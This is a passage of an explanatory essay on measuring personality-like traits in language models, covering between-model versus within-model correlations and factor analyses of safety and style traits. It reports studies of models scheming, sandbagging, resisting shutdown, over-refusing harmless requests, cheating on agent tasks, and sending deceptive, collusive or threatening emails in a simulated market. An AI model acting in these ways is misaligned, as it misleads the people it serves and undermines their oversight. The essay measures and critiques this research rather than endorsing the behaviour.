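Suppose that labs differ in how much effort they put into safety, and that each unit of effort raises both honesty and refusal by one unit. Effort has a variance of 1 across models, and each trait also varies independently with a variance of 0.25. The two traits then have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 1.25 each, so their model averages correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.8. Within each model, however, contexts that raise honesty don't affect refusal, so the correlation is 0.

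The psychometric formula from the previous section gives the correlation a researcher would find by testing each model once, in a context drawn separately for each. If half the variance of each trait lies between models, this correlation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Averaging over more contexts per model brings it closer to 0.8, which makes the absence of a within-model correlation harder to notice.

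In this invented world, comparing models from the same lab would reveal more. These models share one level of effort, so honesty and refusal would be uncorrelated among them.

Measuring more traits does not show whether they are related within a model. If all $n$ traits correlate with each other at $r$, the main component has an eigenvalue of $1 + (n-1)r$. Petrova and Burden's eigenvalue of 22.28 for 37 behaviours corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.59. If lab effort affected every behaviour equally with a variance of 1, and each behaviour had a variance of 0.69 of its own, the eigenvalue would be about the same even if all 37 behaviours were unrelated inside every model. The real correlations are not all equal, but the size of the factor can't rule out this possibility.

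*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. It infers this from its finding that a single factor dominates a table of pass-or-fail responses to harmful prompts. The factor alone doesn't support that inference, because labs that train against one kind of harm usually train against others too. The paper also cites interpretability research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusal, which is better evidence because it comes from inside a model.

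The invented example has a real counterpart, with languages in place of labs. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examined whether models rely more on their written reasoning when they are less confident. Across languages, average confidence and average reliance correlated at −0.97. Across questions within a language, the correlation was −0.01. The paper points out that a cause acting on a whole language, such as the models' poorer knowledge of it, would produce this pattern because it would shift both averages without linking confidence and reliance from one question to the next.

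### An invented example of opposite signs

Suppose that persona prompts move warmth and sycophancy together in every model. A prompt for a cheerful companion raises both and a prompt for a strict examiner lowers both, so the two traits correlate at 0.8 within each model. Suppose also that labs that train for warmth train against sycophancy, so training policy moves the two traits in opposite directions across models. If this policy contributes a variance of 0.3 to each trait and independent factors contribute another 0.7, each trait has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.3. The model averages therefore correlate at −0.3.

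The table gives the correlation a researcher would find by testing each model once under its own randomly drawn prompt. The ICC is now the share of variance that lies between models.

| ICC of both traits | Honesty and refusal (0.8 between, 0 within) | Warmth and sycophancy (−0.3 between, 0.8 within) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

Low ICCs are realistic for some behaviours. Zhao and colleagues kept features with ICCs as low as 0.10, meaning that up to 90% of the variance left after their adjustments was between runs of the same model.

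A researcher can give every model the same persona prompt, whereas a psychologist can't control what kind of day each person is having. If the prompt shifts all models equally, the context effect cancels and even a single test per model yields −0.3. The mixture in the table arises when the contexts differ, as when someone compares commercial chatbots that each have their own hidden system prompt.

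In this invented example, the warmer of two finished models is likely to be a little less sycophantic, but adding a cheerful persona to either one is likely to make it more sycophantic. The negative correlation across models may even result from the positive one within each model, if the labs that trained for warmth saw flattery increase and corrected it. A lab that took the table of models as evidence that training for warmth reduces flattery might then end up with more of it.

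### Why spillover is none of these terms

Suppose a lab in the safety-effort example trains one of its models to be more honest. The training produces a new set of weights, with new values of $M$ and $M \times C$ for every trait. Spillover is the resulting change in another trait, such as refusal. The variances and covariances in the sum do not determine spillover, because they describe existing models and contexts rather than the effects of changing a model. Honesty training could raise refusal, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the original models would have had the same scores in each case.

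A correlation between two traits is also symmetric, but spillover may not be. Training for trait A might change trait B while training for B leaves A alone. Hunter and colleagues found that, after supervised fine-tuning, effects in one direction were a poor guide to effects in the other.

Prompts as well as training can cause spillover. For example, a system prompt that asks for honesty can also change refusal, and measuring this effect means comparing the same weights in two contexts, with and without the prompt. A correlation between honesty and refusal across many contexts doesn't measure the effect of that prompt. The two may rise together because some users are suspicious and make a model more careful in general, which an instruction to be honest wouldn't do.

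A before-and-after difference can mislead, because any fine-tuning may shift a model's traits. Hunter and colleagues therefore also trained control copies of the model on examples that targeted no particular trait.

### Where the analogy strains

A released model meets one condition for ergodicity, stationarity, almost automatically. Its weights stay fixed until the developer updates them, and a new conversation normally begins without any memory of earlier ones. The model therefore doesn't improve with practice or tire over a hundred tests as a person would, and researchers can run the tests in any order.

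Homogeneity across models is much more doubtful. Models differ in size, data and training, and in how strongly they react to context. When Trhlik and colleagues compared pairs of writing tasks, the task significantly changed the country preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33 of 60 comparisons, but those of a small Llama model in only 15. A single matrix of within-model correlations may therefore fit neither model well.

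The models in a study are also not a random sample from a population, as the people in a good survey are. For this reason, Bosnjakovic makes no claim about unseen models, and adds that ordinary significance tests overstate the evidence when hundreds of scores per lab come from only three or four models. The models may not be independent, either. In a side experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on text written by another model, and its traits shifted toward those of the source model. The shift tracked the source model's traits closely for one source (a correlation of 0.90) and no better than chance for another.

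Contexts pose a harder problem. A psychologist who samples someone's days at random can generalize to that person's life, but a model has no natural list of contexts to sample from. Federiakin similarly argues that no set of test questions, however large, can be proved to represent a trait, because a trait can show itself in endlessly many situations. The averaging in the equations above needs interchangeable contexts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires this of prompt variants, which may differ in wording but must keep the same task, content and answer format. A news article and a children's tutoring session are not interchangeable in that sense.

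A within-model correlation therefore depends on which contexts the researcher picked, and different sets of contexts can give different but correct values. In the warmth example, persona prompts gave a correlation of 0.8. If warmth and sycophancy are uncorrelated across changes of subject matter, a test that uses persona prompts for half its contexts and changes of subject for the other half will give a correlation of about 0.4, provided that each trait has the same mean and variance in both halves.

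Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write on 100 topics in five formats and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. On average, the model accounted for 40% of the variance, the format for 40%, and the interaction between them for 20%. But the model accounted for 65% of the variance in agreeableness and only 9% in fear. The absolute differences were tiny, with most scores within about a percentage point of a reference text's. Video blog scripts gave the ranking of models that differed most from the other formats' rankings, so a study without them would probably have attributed less of the variance to context.

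A bare question is also a context, so leaving out the framing does not remove the influence of context. In Trhlik and colleagues' main experiments, all five models leaned further toward wealthy countries under the plain prompt than they did on average across the five framings, and their reasoning was more hedged under the plain prompt than in any other framing.

Because models can be copied, a researcher can train one copy, for example to be more honest, leave another unchanged and give both the same test. Psychologists cannot raise the same person twice, so they have to study within-person change through months of diaries. The experiment's result holds only for the starting model, training data and training method used.

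## Trait structure found by comparing many models

Three studies from 2026 looked for across-model structure by running factor analyses on tables of model scores, and each found a different number of factors. In February, Petrova and Burden reported a single general factor behind how well 24 models behave under pressure. In June, Contreras reported five factors behind how 25 models describe themselves. In September, Zhao and colleagues reported six factors behind how 80 models write and act as agents.

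### A general factor of good behaviour

Petrova and Burden grouped their 37 behaviours under honesty, safety, not manipulating users, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming (pursuing hidden goals). The models' overall average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the mean correlation was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained only 7.8%.

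They used *parallel analysis* to check whether chance could produce such a component. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real table, and keeps only the real table's components that are larger than those in 95% of the random tables. Only the first component passed, with an eigenvalue of 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34.

Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours loaded positively on the first component. Avoiding strategic deception had one of the highest loadings, 0.963, and not underperforming on purpose ("sandbagging") had the lowest positive one, 0.232. But nearly every model did well on sandbagging, with an average score of 4.83. When models barely differ on a behaviour, much of the remaining variation is uncorrelated noise, so a low loading isn't evidence that the behaviour is independent of the others. Some of the highest loadings are also less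 impressive than they look, because several behaviours are closely related, such as deception, strategic deception and deception resistance, and counting one trait several times enlarges the first component.

Self-preservation is the one exception, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden write that models with high general scores show less self-preserving behaviour, but under their scoring, the loading implies the opposite. In one scenario, a user asks the model whether it would like its kill switch removed. A model that clearly supports keeping the switch gets a 5, and one that argues against it gets a 1. A high score means less self-preservation, so the negative loading means that models with higher general scores were, if anything, slightly worse at accepting shutdown.

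Neither reading has much support, because the loading is close to zero and corresponds to about 1% of the variance in self-preservation scores. With only 24 models, two unrelated traits will often correlate at anything between −0.4 and 0.4. The strongest negative correlation in the table, −0.26 between self-preservation and rejecting harmful system prompts, is within that range. Petrova and Burden suggest that the exception may reflect a real tension, since an agent has to persist with its goals to be useful but let people interrupt it to be safe. That may be true, but these data show only that self-preservation was roughly unrelated to the other traits.

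The general factor also correlated at 0.72 with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, across the 19 models that have a score. This corresponds to 52% shared variance, but with so few models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, or 16% to 78% shared variance. Capability probably doesn't fully explain the factor. If two behaviours each load 0.9 on the factor, and so correlate at 0.81, and capability affects them only through the factor, they would still correlate at about 0.67 among models of equal capability.

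The ranking also follows the developers closely. The three Claude models came first, second and fourth, and the three Mistral models took the last three places. Developers also had distinctive profiles, with OpenAI's models strongest on robustness (4.43) and weakest on honesty (3.90), and Anthropic's weakest on robustness (3.92). This fits Petrova and Burden's other possible explanation, that the factor is "an artifact of developers applying similar training interventions across objectives". With 24 models from nine developers, their data can't rule it out.

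The judge may also have been partly grading a general impression, which would have led it to give each model similar marks on many behaviours. The judge and the human raters gave similar scores but seldom agreed on which of the listed faults a reply contained. Their F1 score, a measure of overlap on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.11 for faults, though this may just mean that the lists were ambiguous.

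### Five factors in self-descriptions

Most earlier questionnaire studies of language models used questions from human personality tests. When the answers failed to predict behaviour, it was unclear whether models describe themselves inaccurately or human traits don't suit them. Contreras therefore wrote 300 questions about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. In 240 questions, the model rates its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and in the other 60 it chooses one of four responses to a scenario. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times.

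A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors. *Responsiveness* (29 statements) is about adapting to the user, and *Deference* (26) is about staying within the request and withholding judgement. *Verbosity* (19) covers preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help. *Guardedness* (16) is about caution with ambiguous requests, and *Boldness* (10) is about giving original and opinionated answers. Contreras dropped the other 140 statements because they loaded weakly or on more than one factor. The five factors explain 31.2% of the variance in all 240 statements, about half the share that Petrova and Burden's single component explains in their data.

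Contreras checked the result using *Tucker's congruence*, which compares two lists of loadings. A value of 1 means the patterns are identical, and researchers usually treat 0.95 or more as the same factor. Contreras split the 30 runs into two halves, analysed each, and found values of at least 0.957. But both halves contain the same 25 models, and models answer very consistently, so this mainly shows that the measurements are precise. Averaging across runs gave values of at least 0.990, and 218 of the 240 statements kept their main factor.

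Dropping one developer at a time is a harder test, because it changes the models in the sample. In 13 of the 17 reruns, every factor had a congruence of 0.90 or above. But congruence fell to 0.611 for Verbosity without OpenAI's four models, and to 0.806 for Guardedness without Anthropic's three. Even removing a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, lowered it to 0.867 for Boldness. The factors therefore don't come from any one developer's models, although some depend heavily on which developers are included.

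The number of factors is less certain than the factors themselves. Contreras had planned to choose the number by parallel analysis, but that method gave 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret. Contreras then compared solutions with five to nine factors, but did not test fewer than five, and chose five because that solution kept the most statements and replicated best. A strict confirmatory model of the five factors also fitted poorly, scoring 0.528 on an index where the study's plan had required more than 0.90.

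The direction of the statements is also a problem. About half of the original statements describe the opposite of the trait, so that a model can't score high on every trait by agreeing with everything. But in the final versions of Responsiveness and Deference, a model raises its score only by disagreeing with statements, and in Guardedness and Boldness only by agreeing. One Responsiveness statement describes treating instructions as a starting point, and another describes following them exactly even when a different approach would be better. A model scores high by rejecting both, which is hard to interpret as a single attitude to instructions. A general tendency to agree or disagree would also produce correlations like those between the factor scores. Responsiveness correlates positively with Deference (0.43) and negatively with Boldness (−0.63), and Deference correlates negatively with Guardedness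 (−0.64). This tendency may therefore explain part of the structure.

### Six factors in how agents work

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 *trajectories*, step-by-step records of agents at work, from 21 public benchmarks that cover software engineering, web browsing, customer dialogue and other tasks. They used no questionnaires or specially written scenarios. They discarded unusable records, such as very short runs and runs by unidentified harnesses, and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models to analyse.

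They described each trajectory by 318 features. Of these, 211 are *functional*. A language model labelled every step with one or more of ten kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and these features measure how often each kind occurs, when it occurs and what follows it. The other 107 are *linguistic*, and most are the percentage of words in a category such as pronouns, negations or positive emotion. After subtracting the estimated effects of task and harness, the researchers applied three filters.

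1. *Stability within a task.* They split each model's trajectories on a task randomly into two halves and correlated the halves' averages across all combinations of model and task. Because half the data is noisier than all of it, they raised the correlation $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$. Features needed at least 0.7, which means that the halves had to correlate at about 0.54 or more. This removes features that depend on a few odd trajectories, and 179 passed.

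2. *Consistency across tasks.* For each pair of tasks, they correlated the models' scores on one with their scores on the other, and then averaged over the pairs. A model that plans more than its rivals when fixing software should also plan more when it browses the web. The bar was 0.3, because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed that, and 118 features passed.

3. *Discrimination between models.* The ICC had to be at least 0.10, so that at least a tenth of the variance in a feature lay between models. This left 79 features, 31 functional and 48 linguistic. The use of "we" discriminated best, with an ICC of 0.49.

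In separate factor analyses of the two sets, the functional features gave two factors, Planful and Deliberate, which together explain 78% of the variance in that set. The linguistic features gave four, which together explain 71% of the variance in theirs.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Correlation with release date | Correlation with task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | 0.42 | 0.38 |
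| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −0.68 | −0.31 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | −0.06 | −0.11 |

The trait names overstate what the features measure. "Responsible", for instance, measures polite and collaborative wording, not whether a model acts responsibly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest on it by far. The labels behind Planful and Deliberate, which a model assigned, are also rough. When a person labelled the same 56 steps, the two agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found planning in 22 of the steps and the person in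 11.

The correlations do not fully support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that planfulness improves over time and directly helps agents succeed. Newer models tend to be more capable for many reasons, any of which could raise success alongside planning. The success figure is also a raw average over whichever tasks a model attempted, and the sampling balanced successful and failed runs where it could, which probably blurred the differences. The change in style over time is better supported, since release date correlates at −0.68 with Responsible and −0.53 with Energetic. Users who remember older chatbots as chattier and more polite are probably right, at least for agent work.

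To test whether the factors depend on any one type of task, the researchers removed each of the 12 task types in turn and repeated the whole procedure, including the filters. Both functional factors reappeared every time, with an average congruence of 0.99. The linguistic features were less stable, producing four factors in only six of the 12 reruns and between three and six in the others. The Absolutist factor's congruence fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks. Contreras's reruns instead tested whether the factors survive a change of models.

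### The gap between self-report and behaviour

A factor found in questionnaires may describe only how models talk about themselves. To test this, Contreras gave the 25 models 20 everyday prompts, such as a question about when the Roman Empire fell and a plan to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. Each model answered every prompt five times. Three judge models rated all 2,500 replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table gives the correlations between the scores across models.

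| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models broadly agreed about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched either group's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noisy human ratings don't explain the mismatch. Contreras estimated how strongly self-descriptions and human ratings would correlate if all the measurements were perfectly reliable, and four of the five correlations stayed between −0.18 and 0.26. The fifth, for verbosity,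 rose to 0.71, but self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

On Responsiveness, self-reports agreed much more with the judge models' ratings than with people's, possibly because training gives judges and the models they rate similar standards for how a helpful assistant sounds. The difference is only just statistically significant and would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. It is still a reason not to validate a questionnaire with judge models alone, because the judges and the questionnaire may have the same errors.

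With 25 models, the interval around a single correlation extends about 0.4 in each direction, so a moderate link for one factor remains possible. But other studies found the same gap with different methods. Zhao and colleagues gave their models a Big Five questionnaire and compared the scores with the factors from the trajectories. Extraversion and Energetic correlated at 0.07, and Conscientiousness and Planful at 0.12. Agreeableness and Responsible correlated at −0.20, when a positive correlation was expected. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30.

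*The Personality Illusion* tested whether self-reported traits were linked to behaviour within each model. It gave 12 post-trained models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model abandons its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. It prompted each model in 27 slightly different set-ups. Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, and Qwen3 235B reached 82% agreement in direction. When told to adopt an agreeable persona, models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to the user hardly changed.

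Contreras's five factors are therefore compatible with Petrova and Burden's general factor. A model that describes itself as bold, verbose and unguarded could do well or badly at resisting manipulation.

### One factor or several

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of traits. Petrova and Burden measured 37 kinds of good behaviour and scored them all on one scale of quality, so a generally well-trained model can score high on all of them. Contreras's statements and Zhao and colleagues' features mostly describe styles, such as brevity or optimism, where neither end of the scale is obviously better, so there is less reason to expect them to rise together.

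Even among safety tests, the number of factors depends on what the tests cover. A single factor dominated in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, where all the prompts were harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight varied safety benchmarks and found that one factor fitted badly, explaining 47% of the variance, while three factors explained 77%. The first was strictness of refusal. Models that refused harmful requests more often did worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, because they refused more of those too. The second factor, based mostly on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01).

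This apparent conflict with a general factor of alignment may come from the two tests measuring different things. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours involves answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the trade-off between strictness and helpfulness was unlikely to appear. Their honesty scenarios also test whether models resist pressure to flatter or deceive, rather than whether they know that a popular belief is false.

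| Study | Models | Measures in the analysis | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 judged behaviours | 1 | 60% |
| Contreras | 25 | 240 self-ratings | 5 | 31% |
| Zhao and colleagues, functional | 80 | 31 counts of actions | 2 | 78% |
| Zhao and colleagues, linguistic | 80 | 48 mostly word counts | 4 | 71% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 3 | 77% |

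The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable. Contreras's 31% refers to all 240 statements, including the 140 left out of the final questionnaire, while Zhao and colleagues' figures cover only the features that passed their filters. Those filters removed 239 of the 318 features, including any that ranked the models too differently from task to task. The six factors therefore describe the consistent part of agents' behaviour and would miss any habits that appear only in certain situations. Contreras kept only statements that load on a single factor, which similarly favours separate factors, because a statement that reflects a general tendency would load on several and be dropped.

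The choice of method also affects the results. Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, which suits the search for a general factor, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Contreras *rotated* their factors. Rotation turns the axes so that each measure loads mainly on one factor, which makes the factors easier to name. The total variance explained stays the same, but it is usually spread more evenly among the factors.

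Rotation can greatly change how much variance each factor explains. After rotation, Planful and Deliberate explain 43% and 35% of the variance in the functional features. Undoing the rotation, using the loadings that Zhao and colleagues published, gives one factor with about 70% and another with about 8%, close to the 60% and 8% of Petrova and Burden's first two components. The large factor amounts to how much an agent plans and analyses rather than reads and executes. Some of its dominance comes from how the features are defined, because the share of planning steps and the chance that planning follows reasoning will both rise in any model that plans more. By contrast, the largest unrotated factor in the linguistic features explains only about 30%, so models' writing does vary in several ways.

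Researchers who study capabilities have had the same disagreement. Petrova and Burden cite one analysis of 29 models that found three factors in 27 cognitive tasks, and another of 591 models that found a general factor explaining 66% of the variance.

### Fewer models than measures

Factor analysis of people usually involves hundreds of respondents and a few dozen questions. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, and Contreras tested 25 on 240 statements. Data from 24 models can have at most 23 independent dimensions, so some of the 37 behaviours will look like combinations of others even if they are unrelated.

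Small samples also make each correlation imprecise. With 24 independent models, a correlation of 0.54, Petrova and Burden's average, has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.77. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater. More scenarios or repeated runs would not reduce this uncertainty, because they only measure the same few models more precisely.

In parallel analysis, random numbers in a table of this size produced first eigenvalues of up to about 5.34, or 14% of the variance. Petrova and Burden's first eigenvalue, 22.28, is about four times as large, so sampling noise did not create their first component. Their claim that there is only one factor has weaker support. The second component's eigenvalue is about 2.9. A real but modest second factor could easily produce that value, and a test with 24 models can't distinguish such a factor from noise.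 They also say that the structure may not be stable, and that the standard checks of sample adequacy can't be computed with fewer models than behaviours.

The other two designs have different weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues have more models than features in each analysis, but many of the 80 models are successive versions from the same few developers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers many models but very few measures, and two of its three factors depend on two benchmarks each, so one unusual benchmark could change either factor.

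Few organisations build language models, so adding models to a study is harder than recruiting more people. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40 reliably, and the 25 in the questionnaire study already come from 17 developers. Hunter and colleagues avoided the shortage by analysing altered copies of one model at a time, and found much the same three factors in all three models.

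## Why traits correlate across models

A factor like Petrova and Burden's can come from at least four sources besides a link between traits inside each model. Labs train many traits at once. Some models are newer or more capable than others. Models inherit habits from shared training data, ancestor models and teacher models. And on questionnaires, a model may lean toward one end of the scale regardless of the question.

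### Shared training recipes

A lab's written guidelines cover honesty, refusal, manipulation and much else, so a lab that works harder at applying them will tend to improve its models in all of these areas together, as in the invented example of safety effort.

Labs differ in how they do character training. In *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), a post for the independent research group Resolution, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving argue that competition barely constrains the character a lab gives its models.

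| Lab | Form of the guidelines | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly broad traits, in a constitution addressed to the model | Several stages of training |
| OpenAI | Mostly rules, with a chain of command, in the Model Spec | Post-training |
| xAI | A short list of policies and an emphasis on truth-seeking | Partly the system prompt |
| Google DeepMind | 23 rules for Sparrow, an early chatbot; undocumented for later models | Undocumented for later models |

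Labs that write down their aims can train on them in different ways. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* has Claude rank its own replies by how well they fit its intended traits, and a second model learns preferences from those rankings. In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, the model learns the text of the Model Spec and reasons about it before answering. Some of Grok's character comes from its system prompt, so researchers who test the model without that prompt may get different scores from those who test the product.

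### How consistently labs rank

Bosnjakovic measured how much labs differ across 18 dimensions of behaviour. Each test item is a passage of two to four sentences with four blanks. For one blank, the model chooses from five options that range from one end of the dimension to the other. The other three blanks are decoys. On 14 of the dimensions, one end is a clear failing, such as overconfidence or *false balance* (treating weak and strong evidence as equal). The other four measure leanings that have no correct answer, such as the model's attitude to existing institutions.

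For each of the 14 failings, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with complete data from 1 (least of the failing) to 5. Kendall's *W* measures how well such rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of rankings (14), *n* is the number of labs (5), and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each lab's rank total and the mean total, 42.

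| Lab | Total of 14 ranks | Deviation from 42 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23 | −19 | 361 |
| OpenAI | 32 | −10 | 100 |
| Mistral | 39 | −3 | 9 |
| Google | 53 | 11 | 121 |
| Meta | 63 | 21 | 441 |

The squares add up to 1,032, which gives *W* = 0.527. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.49 between pairs of failings, close to the average of 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found between behaviours. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 failings, and Meta came last on ten.

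The 14 rankings overlap in content. Five concern forms of sycophancy, and two are versions of the same false-balance test. But dropping all five sycophancy tests and one of the false-balance tests only lowers *W* to 0.46, so the agreement doesn't depend on this overlap.

On the leanings, Bosnjakovic found no consistent order (*W* = 0.289) and concluded that labs differ reliably in how well they avoid failings but not in ideology. The evidence for the conclusion about ideology is weak. Only three of the four leanings had complete data, and with three rankings, *W* averages 0.33 by chance. Even a *W* of 0.527 would not have been statistically significant.

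Agreement between the rankings also doesn't prove that the labs cause it. If the traits correlate across models for any reason, then even with the 18 models grouped at random, a group that happened to contain the weakest models would rank low on most traits. A stricter test would reshuffle the models among the labs many times and check whether the real grouping gives a higher *W* than the random ones.

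Much of Meta's low standing, for example, comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). On false balance, where lower is better, it scored 2.23, while Meta's two other models scored 1.44 and 1.34. The model that scored 1.34 beat every Anthropic model, but Meta's average was the worst of any lab. Without the small model, Meta moves from fifth to third on false balance and emotional sycophancy, but stays last on moral sycophancy and two other failings. Bosnjakovic kept the model in the analysis because companies use cheap models like it.

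Overall, models from the same lab differed about as much as the labs did. The standard deviation of the lab averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical standard deviation within a lab. Even if labs had no effect, averages of three models would have a standard deviation about 0.6 times the within-lab figure. A ratio of 1 therefore implies that the lab accounts for roughly 40% of the variance between models, and differences between models from the same lab account for the rest.

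An analyst can reduce lab effects by subtracting each lab's average from its models' scores before correlating them. The correction is incomplete because several traits will still shift together when a lab changes its recipe between two models. It also removes effects that don't come from the recipe, since a lab's models tend to share pretraining data, architecture and system configuration.

### Where the lab is a poor guide

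The size of the lab effect varies with the trait and the lab. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size or generation did. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing that a model came from one of those two labs does little to predict how often it cooperates.

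Affonso also compared the words that models used when explaining their moves, and measured how closely the models grouped by developer with a *silhouette score*. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a model is closer to its own group than to any other. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, so they formed a recognisable cluster. OpenAI's scored between −0.54 and −0.68, so each was closer to some other developer's models than to OpenAI's other models. When Anthropic was excluded, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different ones. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitutional training instils more consistent habits, but acknowledges that observational data can't establish the cause.

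A simulated market showed no sign of a lab effect. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and emailed one another. A judge model, backed by checks against the simulator's records, classed 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The rates of misaligned emails had an average standard deviation of 10.04 percentage points within a family of models, but the averages of the three families had a standard deviation of only 2.17 points. That is less than the roughly 5 points expected by chance for families of about four models if the developer made no difference.

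That comparison covers only three families, however, and some models sent as few as 21 emails, which makes their rates noisy and inflates the spread within families. Still, Anthropic's models had the highest average rate (15.2%), even though they ranked best in Bosnjakovic's tests. Doing well on sycophancy evidently doesn't guarantee that a lab's models will behave well in a competitive market.

Google's models differ even more widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the worst rate of the 20 models tested, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic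 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Knowing the developer is therefore quite useful for predicting how often a model from those two labs cheats, but almost useless for Google's models.

### Capability

A model needs knowledge to give true answers and some skill to notice that a user is manipulating it. More capable models may therefore score better on many safety tests without having better dispositions. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability across dozens of models. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and urged researchers to study properties that can be separated from capability.

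Their data came from the models of 2024, and later results depend on the trait. Petrova and Burden's general factor correlated strongly with capability. But Li and colleagues found that a model's business performance did not predict its rate of misaligned emails, though with 13 models they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Affonso's models coordinated with a partner at similar rates, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates differed 48-fold. Capability probably matters most when a model can fail a test through ignorance, and less when it must choose between two actions it understands equally well.

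The usual way to remove the effect of capability is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how two traits would correlate among equally capable models. If *x* and *y* are the traits and *z* is capability,

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose honesty and refusal correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 with capability. The partial correlation between honesty and refusal, controlling for capability, is (0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.22, so capability would account for most of the original correlation.

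The correction depends on how accurately capability is measured. If a fifth of the variance in the capability index is noise, the true correlations with capability are about 0.78 instead of 0.7, and the partial correlation between honesty and refusal falls to about −0.03. An analyst who ignored the noise would have wrongly reported a modest link between the two.

Capability is also a proxy for a lab's funding. A rich lab can afford both more computing power and more safety training, so controlling for capability also removes part of the lab effect. That is fine if the aim is to see what correlation remains, but it makes the effects of capability and lab hard to separate.

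### Release date

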